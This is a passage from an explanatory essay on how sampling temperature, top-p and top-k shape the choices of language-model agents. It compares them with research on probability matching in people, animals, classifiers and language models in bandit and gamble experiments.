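pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, give the equivalent form that software uses, which divides every token's score by T before applying the softmax. The two forms agree because the softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and dividing an exponent by T is the same as taking the power 1/T.

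For the model that gives "blue" 70% and "red" 30%, the power at T = 0.5 is 2, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, and dividing by their sum gives about 84% and 16%. At T = 2 the formula takes square roots, which gives about 60% and 40%. At T = 1 the power is 1, so the program samples the model's own distribution. As T approaches 0, the ratio of "blue" to "red" grows without limit. It rises from 7 to 3 at T = 1 to about 4,800 to 1 at T = 0.1, where the program almost always picks "blue", the token greedy decoding would pick. The tokens keep the same ranking by probability at every temperature.

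| Temperature | Says "blue" | Correct guesses | Expected log score as a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 54.2% | −0.63 |
| 1 | 70% | 58% | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 63.8% | −0.68 |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 69.4% | −1.29 |
| near 0 | almost 100% | almost 70% | falls without limit |

Lowering the temperature makes a calibrated model's guesses right more often but makes its token probabilities less accurate as forecasts, so anyone who wants to use those probabilities as a measure of confidence should read them before the software applies the temperature. By contrast, if a model would most likely write "70%" when asked for the chance of rain, a lower temperature makes it write "70%" more consistently but doesn't change the number itself.

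Two related settings remove unlikely tokens instead of reweighting all of them. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, so a top-k of 1 is greedy decoding, as Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values* notes. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to p. In the example in Google Cloud's *content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 leaves only A and B. Both settings usually leave two likely candidates in place. With "blue" at 70% and "red" at 30%, a top-p of 0.95 keeps both, and the agent's choices still match those probabilities.

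### Small errors over a long task

Suppose that at every step an agent assigns a 98% probability to a sound action and 2% to a damaging one, and that a single token names each action. At T = 1, its chance of completing 100 steps without damage is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so its chance of taking at least one damaging action is about 87%. At T = 0.5, the probability of the damaging action at each step falls from 2% to 0.02²/(0.02² + 0.98²), or about 0.04%, and the chance of at least one damaging action in 100 steps falls to about 4%.

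| Temperature | Damaging action at each step | At least one in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 2% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 0.38% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 4% |

High temperatures do even more harm when many tokens share the 2%. If 1,000 stray tokens split it equally, T = 2 raises their combined probability to 82%, because taking the square root boosts small probabilities proportionally far more than large ones. Since vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, text sampled at high temperatures tends to become incoherent, which is a good reason to combine temperature with top-p or top-k.

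The calculation also assumes that the damaging action is always the less likely one. If the model gives it 60% at one of the 100 steps, the agent takes it at that step 69% of the time at T = 0.5, and on every run with greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature reduces slips, but it also makes the agent more likely to take a damaging action when the model gives that action the highest probability.

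### Temperature acts on tokens, not on actions

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely action when an action takes more than one token to name. Suppose an agent gives "wait" a probability of 0.45, "go north" 0.20, "go south" 0.20 and "go east" 0.15. The first token is "go" with probability 0.55, so greedy decoding never selects "wait".

Intermediate temperatures cause the same problem more gradually. At T = 0.5, the program squares the probabilities of the first tokens, 0.45 and 0.55, and "wait" drops to 40%. Squaring the probabilities of the four whole actions instead would raise "wait" to 66%.

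| Chance that the agent waits | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature on tokens | 47% | 45% | 40% | 0% |
| Temperature on whole actions | 34% | 45% | 66% | 100% |

So the effect of temperature can depend on how the developer named the actions. Renaming the moves to "north", "south" and "east" would give every action its own first token. Greedy decoding would then select the wait action, provided the new names didn't change the model's preferences.

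No renaming helps if the agent reasons in writing before it acts, because the action then depends on everything the agent has written. Suppose 70% of an agent's traces argue for going north and 30% for going south, and the agent then names the direction its trace favours 99% of the time. It goes north with probability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 69.6%. Halving the temperature of the final token alone raises the 99% to 99.99%. The agent then goes north 70.0% of the time, so its choices still match the 70/30 split almost perfectly. As with the "Safe" and "Unsafe" decisions, the reasoning has already determined the answer by the final token, so nearly all the randomness comes from the earlier tokens.

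Lowering the temperature throughout the trace affects hundreds of small wording choices, and their combined effect on the conclusion depends on where the traces diverge. If a single token determines the direction, T = 0.5 raises the probability of north from 70% to 84%. But if the arguments for north begin in many different ways while all the arguments for south begin the same way, the opening for south may be the most likely one. Greedy decoding would then choose that opening and conclude south, even though most sampled traces conclude north, just as it produced "go" when waiting was the most likely action.

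Raising the temperature may not make an agent's actions more varied. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, gave Mixtral, an early open-weight model, a bandit problem with two buttons and asked it to write a thought before each press. The agent soon settled on one button, even when both gave the same average reward. Raising the temperature didn't noticeably change this before the agent's text stopped containing an action that the program could read. The temperature formula suggests a reason. If a model favours one button by 1,000 to 1 at temperature 1, it still favours that button by 100 to 1 at temperature 1.5, which is already high enough to degrade the surrounding text.

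Rahn and colleagues had more success by changing the network's internal activations. They recorded the activations just before each decision and averaged them, giving more weight to moments when the choice was still open. Adding the resulting vector to the activations as the model wrote made its actions more varied and its thoughts less certain. They could therefore reach whatever kept the agent on one button through the activations, but not through the token probabilities. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit in reasoning, where temperature varies the choice of token at each step, so a model can produce many solutions that look different but share one strategy.

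### Why temperature can't supply the stakes

Even if temperature did act on whole actions, it would only sharpen or flatten the model's existing preferences, without accounting for the loss from each action. For the doctor whose patient has a 20% chance of being ill, the average loss is 8 from treating and 20 from not treating, but the forecast favours "healthy". If the doctor samples the forecast at various temperatures and acts on the result, the average losses are as follows.

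| Rule | Patients treated | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| T near 0 | almost none | 20 |
| T = 0.5 | 5.9% | 19.3 |
| T = 1 | 20% | 17.6 |
| T = 2 | 33.3% | 16 |
| T extremely high | almost 50% | 14 |
| Maximise expected utility | all | 8 |

More randomness helps here because it leads the doctor to treat more patients. But no temperature brings the average cost down to 14, let alone 8, because flattening a distribution never makes the less likely outcome the more likely one. Raising 0.2 and 0.8 to a power also can't account for a missed illness costing ten times as much as a needless treatment, since those probabilities contain no information about costs. An engineer who tuned the temperature on this task would see results improve with randomness and might conclude that the agent should explore more, when it actually needs to take the costs into account.

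A little algebra makes the point general. Among all distributions π, the one that temperature T produces from a distribution p maximises

Σ π(y) ln p(y) − T Σ π(y) ln π(y).

The proof is the same as for reward training with a KL penalty, except that ln p(y) replaces the reward, T replaces β, and there is no original model to stay close to. The last term, including its minus sign, is larger when probability is more spread out, and T sets its weight. An agent at low temperature therefore maximises the logarithm of the model's own probability.

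After reward training, the output probabilities reflect both the original model's habits and the reward, and lowering the temperature sharpens both. In the earlier example, where the better of two answers starts at 10%, ideal training raises it to 23% with β = 1 and to 45% with β = 0.5. If the model is trained with β = 1 and the temperature of the choice between the two answers is then halved, the 23% falls to 8%. Lowering β strengthens only the reward's influence, while lowering the temperature also squares the original odds of nine to one against the better answer.

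### Measurements in both directions

Whether randomness helps a real agent depends, on this account, on what the model prefers at the steps that matter, and experiments have had mixed results. *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had agents repeatedly improve programs for 20 machine-learning competitions, using feedback from earlier attempts. GPT-4o did best at T = 0, and Grok 3 made its largest improvements on the starting program at that setting. Raising the temperature to 0.8 generally made the proprietary models worse, while the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B changed little and did slightly better at higher settings. The best settings for these 2025 models may not carry over to newer ones, but the general pattern is consistent with compounding, since one stray token can break a program.

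NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Scrouting*, found a large effect in the opposite direction. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search a software repository for the files relevant to a bug report, then write a short handoff document for a larger model, which repairs the bug. On 450 issues outside its training data, the smaller model found the right files at a rate of 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with a single draw at T = 0.9.

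| | Greedy decoding | One draw at T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that produced a handoff | 21.3% | 71.8% |
| Share of the right files that each handoff named | 51.7% | 42.6% |
| Share of the named files that were right | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| Overall find rate | 0.110 | 0.306 |

NS and colleagues explain that greedy decoding makes the searcher less likely to declare a result. The table supports this explanation. The find rate is the share of searches that produced a handoff multiplied by the share of right files in each handoff, and sampling made each handoff somewhat worse but produced more than three times as many. The greedy runs lost 24 issues to technical timeouts, but after allowing for these, sampling is still ahead by a factor of 2.65. On a separate set of 100 tasks, sampling again produced about three times as many handoffs, this time with almost no loss of quality.

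The arithmetic of rare errors may also explain such reluctance. Suppose that at each turn the model assigns 97% probability to searching further and 3% to writing the handoff. Greedy decoding will search until the budget runs out, while sampling at T = 1 has about a 70% chance of writing the handoff at some point in 40 turns (1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70). Compounding over many turns makes a rare but necessary step likely, just as it makes a rare mistake almost inevitable. The 3% is only illustrative, but the example shows that an agent can benefit from sampling even if choosing at random has no merit in itself, because randomness sometimes overrides the model's mistaken preference for searching further.

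A rule that forces a decision would address this fault more directly, and the finished system has one. If the searcher uses up its turns without writing a handoff, the system adds one step in which it must write one. On 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software issues, this step produced 60 handoffs. They named 49.9% of the right files on average, compared with 58.6% for unprompted handoffs, though some of that gap probably reflects harder tasks. Comparing greedy decoding with sampling, with this rule applied to both, would show how much of the gain requires randomness. NS and colleagues also tried 50 steps of reinforcement learning, without improvement. Their explanation is that the model could already find files when it committed to an answer, and that sampling had already restored that commitment.

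If a high temperature is useful at some steps and harmful at others, no single setting will suit a whole reply. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to set the temperature at each token based on the model's internal state, rewarding it when the final answer to a maths problem was correct. The network learned to set high temperatures for uncertain stretches of reasoning and low ones for calculations, recalled facts and final answers. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 40.9% accuracy over six maths tests with this method, compared with 37.6%, 38.5% and 39.6% when trained with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. The gain over the best fixed setting is small, though it appeared in a smaller model too (30.5% against 29.4%).

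### Which models still let users set it

Developers who build on leading commercial models often can no longer set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, they should omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values return an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a reference page for an earlier model in the series, lists the limits: temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top-p must be unset or at least 0.99 but below 1, and top-k isn't available. These values leave the model's own distribution almost unchanged. According to Anthropic's guide, developers can still choose an effort level, which controls how deeply the model reasons.

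Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a custom temperature but ignores it, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. In its developer guide, Google describes the sampling settings as deprecated and tells users to remove them. A program that relied on T = 0 for consistent actions will therefore keep running, but the setting will have no effect. As the software developer Schmalbach points out, a successful request doesn't show that an application's output still behaves as its developer expected.

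OpenAI tied the temperature setting to reasoning in its GPT-5 series. A post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 models*, records that a user who set the temperature to 0.2 on the original GPT-5 models got an error because only the default of 1 was allowed. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in a proposed code change on GitHub, the later GPT-5.4 accepts temperature and top-p settings only when reasoning effort is set to "none". Developers can therefore adjust the randomness of GPT-5.4's final answer only by turning off the reasoning that would otherwise have determined that answer.

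With these restrictions, a developer can't turn a sampled policy into a greedy one by changing a setting. If the model spreads its probability over several actions, either its training or the software around it has to narrow the choice. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can still pick any temperature, as NS and colleagues did when they fixed their searcher at 0.9.

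## Do people and language models choose in proportion to probability?

In the card game, a calibrated model that acts on one sample at temperature 1 should probability match, but only experiments can show whether real decision-makers do. Psychologists have run such experiments on people since the 1950s, and researchers who test language models have reused their designs and repeated some of their mistakes.

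### Guessing games with people and animals

In the standard task, a green or a red light comes on in each trial, and participants earn a small payment for predicting which. Green has a 70% chance of coming on in each trial, regardless of earlier trials. Early experimenters found that people predicted green on about 70% of trials. Koehler and James (2014) review later work in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* and point out that people still match their predictions to the probabilities when the experimenter states them at the start, so slow learning can't be the whole explanation.

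Koehler and James's own version used ten pairs of upside-down cups, each with one green cup and one red. Before the participant arrived, the experimenter hid a dollar coin under one cup of each pair, choosing the colour with a ten-sided die that had seven green faces. The participant made all ten guesses before seeing any result. The two most common responses were ten greens, which is the best strategy, and seven greens with three reds, which is matching. Participants then compared two imaginary players who had used these strategies. Over 40% of the people who had matched said the all-green player would earn more. When other participants made the comparison before playing, more of them chose green every time.

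The way an experimenter presents the task can change the results a great deal, as two of the studies in the review show.

| Presentation | Matched | Always chose the likeliest option |
|---|---|---|
| One 70/30 game, played ten times | 38% | 44% |
| Ten different-looking 70/30 games | 3% | 70% |
| Guessing five cards, described as a lottery | 61% | 15% |
| Guessing five cards, described as a test of statistical skill | 37% | 43% |

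The odds were the same within each pair of rows. In the last condition, the experimenters also advised people to reconsider their first answers.

Money, feedback and practice reduce matching too. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) paid participants for each correct prediction and, after every 50 trials, told them their own score and the score that the best strategy would have earned. Participants counted as maximisers if they chose the better option at least 50 times in a row. In an experiment with 300 trials, 6 of 16 people met this standard, and in one with 1,800 trials, 8 of 12 did.

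Feedback helps even when it contains no new information. In another experiment that Koehler and James describe, participants knew the exact probabilities from the beginning, yet those who saw the result of each guess moved further towards the best strategy than those who didn't. They suggest that ordinary conditioning explains this. Guessing green earns a reward more often, so the habit grows stronger without any reasoning about strategy.

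Conditioning would also help to explain why some animals do better than adult humans. Monkeys, rats and young children tend to maximise in these tasks, whereas pigeons, fish and cockroaches tend to match. The comparison is not quite fair, because animal experiments usually involve food and many more trials. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) therefore gave people and Guinea baboons closely matched tasks, in which they picked one of two or three shapes on a screen. One shape was rewarded 70% of the time. People made about 70% correct choices at first and improved over 240 trials, faster with three shapes than with two. The baboons maximised with both two and three shapes.

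In another version, a wrong choice left only the correct shape on the screen, and the baboon got its food by touching that. A mistake then delayed the food only a little, and the baboons stopped maximising and instead chose at random or kept touching the same part of the screen. Maximising seems to take some effort even for baboons, and they make that effort only when mistakes carry a larger penalty.

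### Why people match

One explanation is that matching is a mental shortcut that people fail to correct. West and Stanovich (2003), in *Is probability matching smart?*, gave guessing problems to 1,557 university students and found that most did not always choose the most likely option. Those who always did reported higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Matchers more often believed that a long run of one outcome makes the other more likely.

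In Koehler and James's account of the shortcut, people who hear that a die has seven green faces and three red ones immediately expect seven greens and three reds in ten rolls. This is a good forecast, but they then use it as a plan for their guesses. Ten games that look different don't form an obvious sequence to forecast, which would explain why so few people matched when the games looked different. If this account is right, people who match make the same mistake as an agent that uses its predictive distribution as its policy.

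Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, argue that some people match because they are searching for a pattern in the sequence. Anyone who found a real pattern would predict each colour as often as it occurred. In one experiment, the sequence was random for the first half and followed a pattern in the second. People who had matched in the first half were more likely to discover the pattern than those who had maximised.

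But searching for patterns doesn't require matching, as Yudkowsky argued about the card game. Koehler and James also tested directly whether the search causes matching. They told some participants only that 40 draws from a bag had produced 30 green marbles and 10 red ones, and asked how many of the next 20 draws they wanted to bet on each colour. These participants had no sequence to search and no way to use a pattern, yet they matched as much as people who saw every marble and guessed one draw at a time. Pattern search may well keep some people matching in long experiments, but matching evidently occurs without it.

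Gaissmaier and Schooler found that other participants used a simpler rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a guess after a success and changes it after a failure. With two colours, this always means guessing the colour that came up last. If blue comes up on 70% of trials, the rule guesses "blue" on 70% of them and is right 58% of the time, just as a matcher would be. Someone could follow it without knowing anything about the probabilities. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* also identifies reliance on recent outcomes as a main cause, and win-stay, lose-shift is the extreme case because it uses only the last trial.

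*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) offers the explanation closest to how language models work. It proposes that people can't calculate a full posterior, so they think of one or a few possibilities, with likelier ones coming to mind more often, and act on those. Someone guessing when a cake will be ready might recall one or two baking times. Across many people, the guesses in such problems spread out in the same way as the real quantities instead of clustering around a single best answer.

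Vul and colleagues argue that acting on one draw from a belief can be a good use of time. Suppose someone who is 70% confident in blue draws a colour from that belief before each guess. Acting on one draw gives 58% correct guesses, and taking the majority of three gives about 61%. If each draw takes a second, one draw yields more correct guesses per minute than three as long as the rest of the task takes less than about 33 seconds per guess. The argument depends on being able to make many quick, low-stakes guesses, so it wouldn't justify choosing a medical treatment or deleting a database based on one draw.

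Koehler and James doubt that matching has a single cause, and these explanations are compatible. But we can't tell from a person's choice rates alone which one applies, because any of them can lead someone to choose green 70% of the time.

### Classifiers that match without sampling

Computer programs can also match probabilities without choosing anything at random. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, studied image classifiers, which assign each picture the label with the highest score. If 30% of the dogs in the training pictures are labeled "cat", and training continues until the network reproduces every training label, the network also calls about 30% of new dogs cats. The other classes are hardly affected. The best guess for any new dog is "dog", since 70% of the training dogs have that label, but the network makes roughly the errors a probability matcher would.

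In a second experiment the only labels were "animal" and "object", and Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled 30% of the cats as objects. The network then called roughly 30% of new cats objects while classifying other animals almost normally, although nobody had told it which animals were cats. Nakkiran and Bansal call this distributional generalisation, because the network reproduces the distribution of the training labels as well as their average accuracy. They also varied the share of wrong labels for one class from 0 to 100%, and the network's use of the wrong label rose roughly in proportion. An ideal classifier would ignore the wrong label until it became the majority and then switch to it completely.

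The simplest classifier that behaves like this gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. The most similar picture to a new dog is usually another dog, and 30% of the training dogs are labelled "cat". Nakkiran and Bansal prove that this nearest-neighbour method reproduces label frequencies under mild assumptions, and they suspect that large networks work in a similarly local way. The effect also appears in decision trees and other methods that don't use the log score, so the log score is not responsible for it.

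Such a network gives the same picture the same label every time, so probability matching shows up only across different pictures, such as a hundred different dogs. Greedy decoding can't remove the matching, because the network already picks its top label. By the same reasoning, an agent trained on records in which people took a bad action in 30% of similar cases might take that action in about 30% of new cases at any temperature.

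The effect depends on fitting the training data exactly. When Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training early, the network didn't reproduce the wrong labels even on the training pictures, and the 30% error rate on new cats disappeared. A weaker network that couldn't tell cats from dogs didn't show the effect either. Most pretraining text is repeated too few times for a language model to memorise all of it, so this matching is more of a concern when developers train a model repeatedly on a small set of examples.

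### Early tests on language models

In *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, Zaroukian gave the human task to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in November 2024. Each prompt described 100 coin flips, or 100 draws of a black or white ball, in which one outcome had occurred 70 times, and asked the model to predict either the next outcome or the next ten. Some prompts stated the totals and others listed every result. Zaroukian ran each of the 16 prompts 20 times, each time in a new chat.

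For a single prediction, the model almost always named the more common outcome. For ten predictions, it named that outcome 81% of the time for coins and 84% for balls. If the true probabilities were 70% and 30%, about 62% and 64% of its guesses would be correct, compared with 58% for matching and 70% for maximising. Zaroukian concludes that there was no clear evidence of either strategy. When the model saw the individual results, it often began its answer with a wrong count, in one case 62 black balls and 48 white, which adds up to 110. Its choices may therefore have reflected beliefs quite different from the 70% in the prompt.

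The difference between making one prediction and making ten resembles the human results. A model asked for ten outcomes may describe what ten flips usually look like, and a realistic description includes some tails. GPT-4o mini performed well on the single prediction, which is the better guide to what agents would do because they mostly choose one action at a time.

Agents often have to learn the odds by acting. Researchers study this with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", and can learn each arm's average reward only by trying it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on bandits with 10 or 20 coloured buttons and 50 turns. With 10 buttons and written reasoning, the smallest model tried only 40% of the buttons and the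 larger two about 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models settled early on whichever button had given the best rewards so far, and after about ten turns they rarely tried a new one.

This greediness is nearly the opposite of matching, since a matcher would keep returning to the less successful buttons. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also tended to choose the button that appeared most often in its history, which could easily be mistaken for matching. Schmied and colleagues tested this with histories in which an agent had pressed buttons at random and then repeated the last press up to 100 more times. The model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if that button gave low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, though it was still greedy.

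Schmied and colleagues call this frequency bias and suggest that it comes from training on text, where repetitions often continue. A model with this bias favors actions that appear often in the prompt, while a probability matcher chooses each action in proportion to how often it succeeds. In most experiments the successful action also becomes the most common one, so the two behaviors are hard to tell apart unless the researcher writes the action history, as Schmied and colleagues did.

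### Why average choice rates mislead

Agents that behave very differently can have the same average choice rate. Suppose three agents each play many runs of 100 guesses with a pack that is 70% blue. The first makes every guess at random, with a 70% chance of "blue". The second always repeats the colour of the last card. The third picks a colour at the start of each run, choosing blue in 70% of runs, and keeps it for the whole run.

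| Agent | Average share of "blue" | Correct guesses | Standard deviation between runs | Changes guess after an error | Changes guess after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws each guess at random | 70% | 58% | 4.6 points | 50% | 36% |
| Repeats the last card's colour | 70% | 58% | 4.6 points | 100% | 0% |
| Keeps one colour for the whole run | 70% | 58% | 45.8 points | 0% | 0% |

The averages in the second and third columns are identical, but only the first agent samples each choice according to the probabilities. To detect matching, a researcher has to check how much the runs differ and what the agent does after success and failure.

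In an experiment described by Vul and colleagues, people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified new ones. The share of people who put each object in the first category agreed almost perfectly with the probabilities from a Bayesian model. But judging by their individual answers, most people consistently applied just one or two rules, which differed from person to person.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest case for language models. The researchers had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play a game about a space explorer looking for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. In each round, the prompt listed all earlier visits and their results, and the model answered with a single token, X or Y. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers ran 200 for every combination of model, rewards and decoding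 setting. The four decoding settings ranged from "strict" (temperature 0 and top-p 0.5) to "exploratory" (temperature 2 and top-p 1), with two settings at temperature 1 in between.

In one version, both planets had gold 25% of the time. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.5, DeepSeek visited each planet 50% of the time on average, but most runs must have gone almost entirely to one planet. This follows from the spread of ±0.45 that the paper reports around the average. The spread has to be the standard deviation between runs, because the margin of error for an average over 200 runs could not exceed about 0.07. If DeepSeek had chosen evenly at random in every round, the standard deviation would have been 0.05. For people in a comparable experiment, the standard deviation was 0.18.

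| Result in the strict setting | DeepSeek | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal planets: runs with at least 80% of visits to one planet | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Equal planets: changes planet after finding nothing | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Unequal planets: visits to the better planet | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Unequal planets: changes planet after finding nothing | 2% | 1% | 10% |

The models nearly always began with Planet X, which the prompt mentioned first, and an early success there often led them to stay. When the planets were equal, this didn't reduce the gold they found on average, since every policy finds gold 25% of the time. For the same reason, results from equal planets can't be used to tell whether an agent matches or maximises. But an agent can't know in advance that the planets are equal, and one that never tries the other planet will do badly if that planet is better.

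The version with unequal planets can test for matching. X had gold 75% of the time and Y 25%, so a matcher would visit X on 75% of rounds. In the strict setting, all three models visited X on at least 95% of rounds. X was both the better planet and the one they tended to try first, so the experiment can't show how much of this success came from learning. Position can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek visited X far less often when the planets were equal. Swapping the rewards would have separated the effect of learning from that of position.

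Higher temperatures changed this behaviour little. With equal planets in the exploratory setting, DeepSeek's standard deviation between runs was still 0.37. Gemini was an exception with unequal planets. Its visits to X fell to 65%, and its total fell from 74 finds in the strict setting to 50. Invalid answers, which Wang and colleagues blame for the drop, made up only about 2% of all answers. Visiting X just 65% of the time would by itself lower the expected total to 57.5, so most of the loss came from worse choices.

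Wang and colleagues also fitted a standard learning model to the choices. It keeps a running estimate of each planet's value and uses a number called the inverse temperature to convert the difference between the estimates into a choice. They report slow learning and an inverse temperature close to 5, the maximum they allowed. They conclude that the language models learn little from each result and choose almost deterministically.

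The fit doesn't fully support the second half of that conclusion. At an inverse temperature of 5, an agent that values X at 0.25 and Y at 0 picks X about 78% of the time, so it would change planets much more often than the 3% seen in two of the models. Something else probably keeps those models on the same planet, and a tendency to repeat earlier choices is an obvious candidate. Wang and colleagues suggest adding this tendency to future models. This tendency would also fit the frequency bias in Gemma 2, because each visit to X adds another X to the next prompt.

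Sampling every action separately therefore doesn't make an agent's actions independent. The first few draws can determine the rest of a run, as seems to have happened with the Mixtral agent that settled on one of two equally good buttons. A developer who tests such an agent once may see consistent behaviour and not realise that another run would consistently do something else.

### Reasoning models, conversational models and people

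Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, avoided the problem of self-reinforcing histories by asking for separate choices. They gave 20 language models and 360 people pairs of gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100 against another prospect. They varied the order of the gambles, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. Each model answered every version ten times at temperature 1. They then calculated how closely the choices correlated with those of an agent that always maximises expected payoff.

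The leading models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with the maximiser. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational, had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people are known to depart from maximising.

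A low correlation doesn't imply matching. The conversational models usually gave the same answer each time they saw the same version of a choice, but swapping the order of the gambles or rewording gains as losses often changed that answer. Averaged over all the versions, such a model might pick a gamble 60% of the time without having a 60% chance of picking it in any one version.

Ge and colleagues treated the 360 people as one population, so if 60% of them picked a gamble, the data record a probability of 0.6. That could mean that each person was undecided, or that 60% were sure to pick the gamble and the rest were sure not to. Repeated answers from one model measure how consistent it is, but single answers from many people also reflect the differences between them. We can therefore infer little about how any one person chooses from the finding that language models are more decisive than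 people.

Agents in real use usually see past results instead of stated odds. When Ge and colleagues replaced the probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the conversational models moved much further from the maximiser, as did smaller open-weight reasoning models. The leading reasoning models moved away less, and people moved slightly closer.

Ge and colleagues trace the divide to training in mathematical reasoning, because the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B resembled the maximiser far more than the ordinary chat version did. When they compared successive stages of training in open models, they found that neither preference tuning nor reward training had a systematic effect, even though reward training would ideally produce a policy that puts nearly all its probability on the best answer. They suggest that the initial supervised stage, in which a model learns from written examples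 of reasoning, may matter most.

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring probability matching itself. In its game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red or green equally often. The player tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and must then name the biased one. Only the final answer counts, so the best answer is always the button most likely to be the biased one. People completed 4,600 games, and language models completed more than 55,000.

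The researchers fitted a model of how evidence becomes a choice. If a player remembers all the evidence equally well and has no favourite button, the model gives the probability of naming button k as

pₖ^κ / Σ pⱼ^κ,

where pₖ is the posterior probability that button k is the biased one. This is the temperature formula applied to beliefs instead of tokens, with κ in place of 1/T. At κ = 1 the player matches exactly. If the posterior for the four buttons is 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the player's choices are as follows.

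| κ | Chance of naming the most probable button | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | Random |
| 0.5 | 42% | Between random and matching |
| 1 | 60% | Matching |
| 3 | 96% | Close to always choosing the best |

κ was near 0 for the weakest language models, nearer 1 for those of middling ability, and far above 1 for the best. Letting a model reason for longer usually raised κ. It also reduced the model's preference for particular buttons and helped it weigh early and late evidence equally. GPT-5 mini, the best language model, found the biased button 61% of the time, about as often as the average person, but the top quarter of people did about 7 percentage points better. Reasoning improved the final answers much more than it improved the choice of which buttons to test.

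Some models of middling ability choose roughly in proportion to the evidence, and longer reasoning moves them towards choosing the best option. A value near 1 could also come from a model that always names the button it thinks most likely but often miscalculates which one that is. Such a model would also name the best button more often when the evidence is strong than when it is weak. To distinguish this from matching, researchers could compare short and long games that lead to the same posterior. A model that matches probabilities would name the best button equally often in both, while one that miscalculates should do worse in the long games, where it has more evidence to combine.

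In these experiments, probability matching occurred mostly in models that reasoned little or poorly. The more common faults were sticking to an early choice and changing the answer when the wording changed. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from 2025, so later models may behave differently.

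## Do language models act on the probabilities they report?

In the button game, the researchers could calculate what a player ought to believe, but they had to infer its actual belief from its choices. Researchers can ask a language model for a probability directly, but its answer may not be the belief it acts on. For example, a model might report a 20% chance that a patient is ill and then recommend treatment. It produces the report and the recommendation as separate pieces of text, and the recommendation need not depend on the 20% figure.

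### Why choices alone don't reveal beliefs

A doctor who treats a patient might think the illness is likely, or might think it is unlikely but terrible to miss. The probability above which treatment is the better choice depends on how bad each error is. An observer who doesn't know the doctor's utilities therefore can't tell from the decision to treat whether the doctor thinks the probability of illness is 15% or 85%.

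Observing more of an agent's choices helps surprisingly little in working out its beliefs and utilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated agents that choose each option with probability proportional to exp(αU), where U is the option's expected utility and α measures how strongly the agent responds to it. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it chooses the best option more consistently. From a realistic number of choices, Helzner could estimate α well but beliefs and utilities only vaguely, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. Replacing half the choices with gambles at stated probabilities, which in principle reveal the utilities, narrowed the utility estimates by less than 1%.

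The estimate of α is still useful for comparing settings. When GPT-4o sorted insurance claims, its α fell as the temperature rose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear trend on the same task. However, Helzner calculates that the experiment could reliably detect only a trend large enough to roughly halve α.

### Agents that nearly maximise utility

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to test reported beliefs without knowing the utilities. They ask whether any agent from a broad class could hold the reported belief and still behave as the model does. The class consists of perturbed utility maximisers, which trade expected utility against a cost on their choice probabilities. If such an agent takes action a with probability qₐ, and that action has expected utility Uₐ under its belief, the agent chooses the probabilities that maximise

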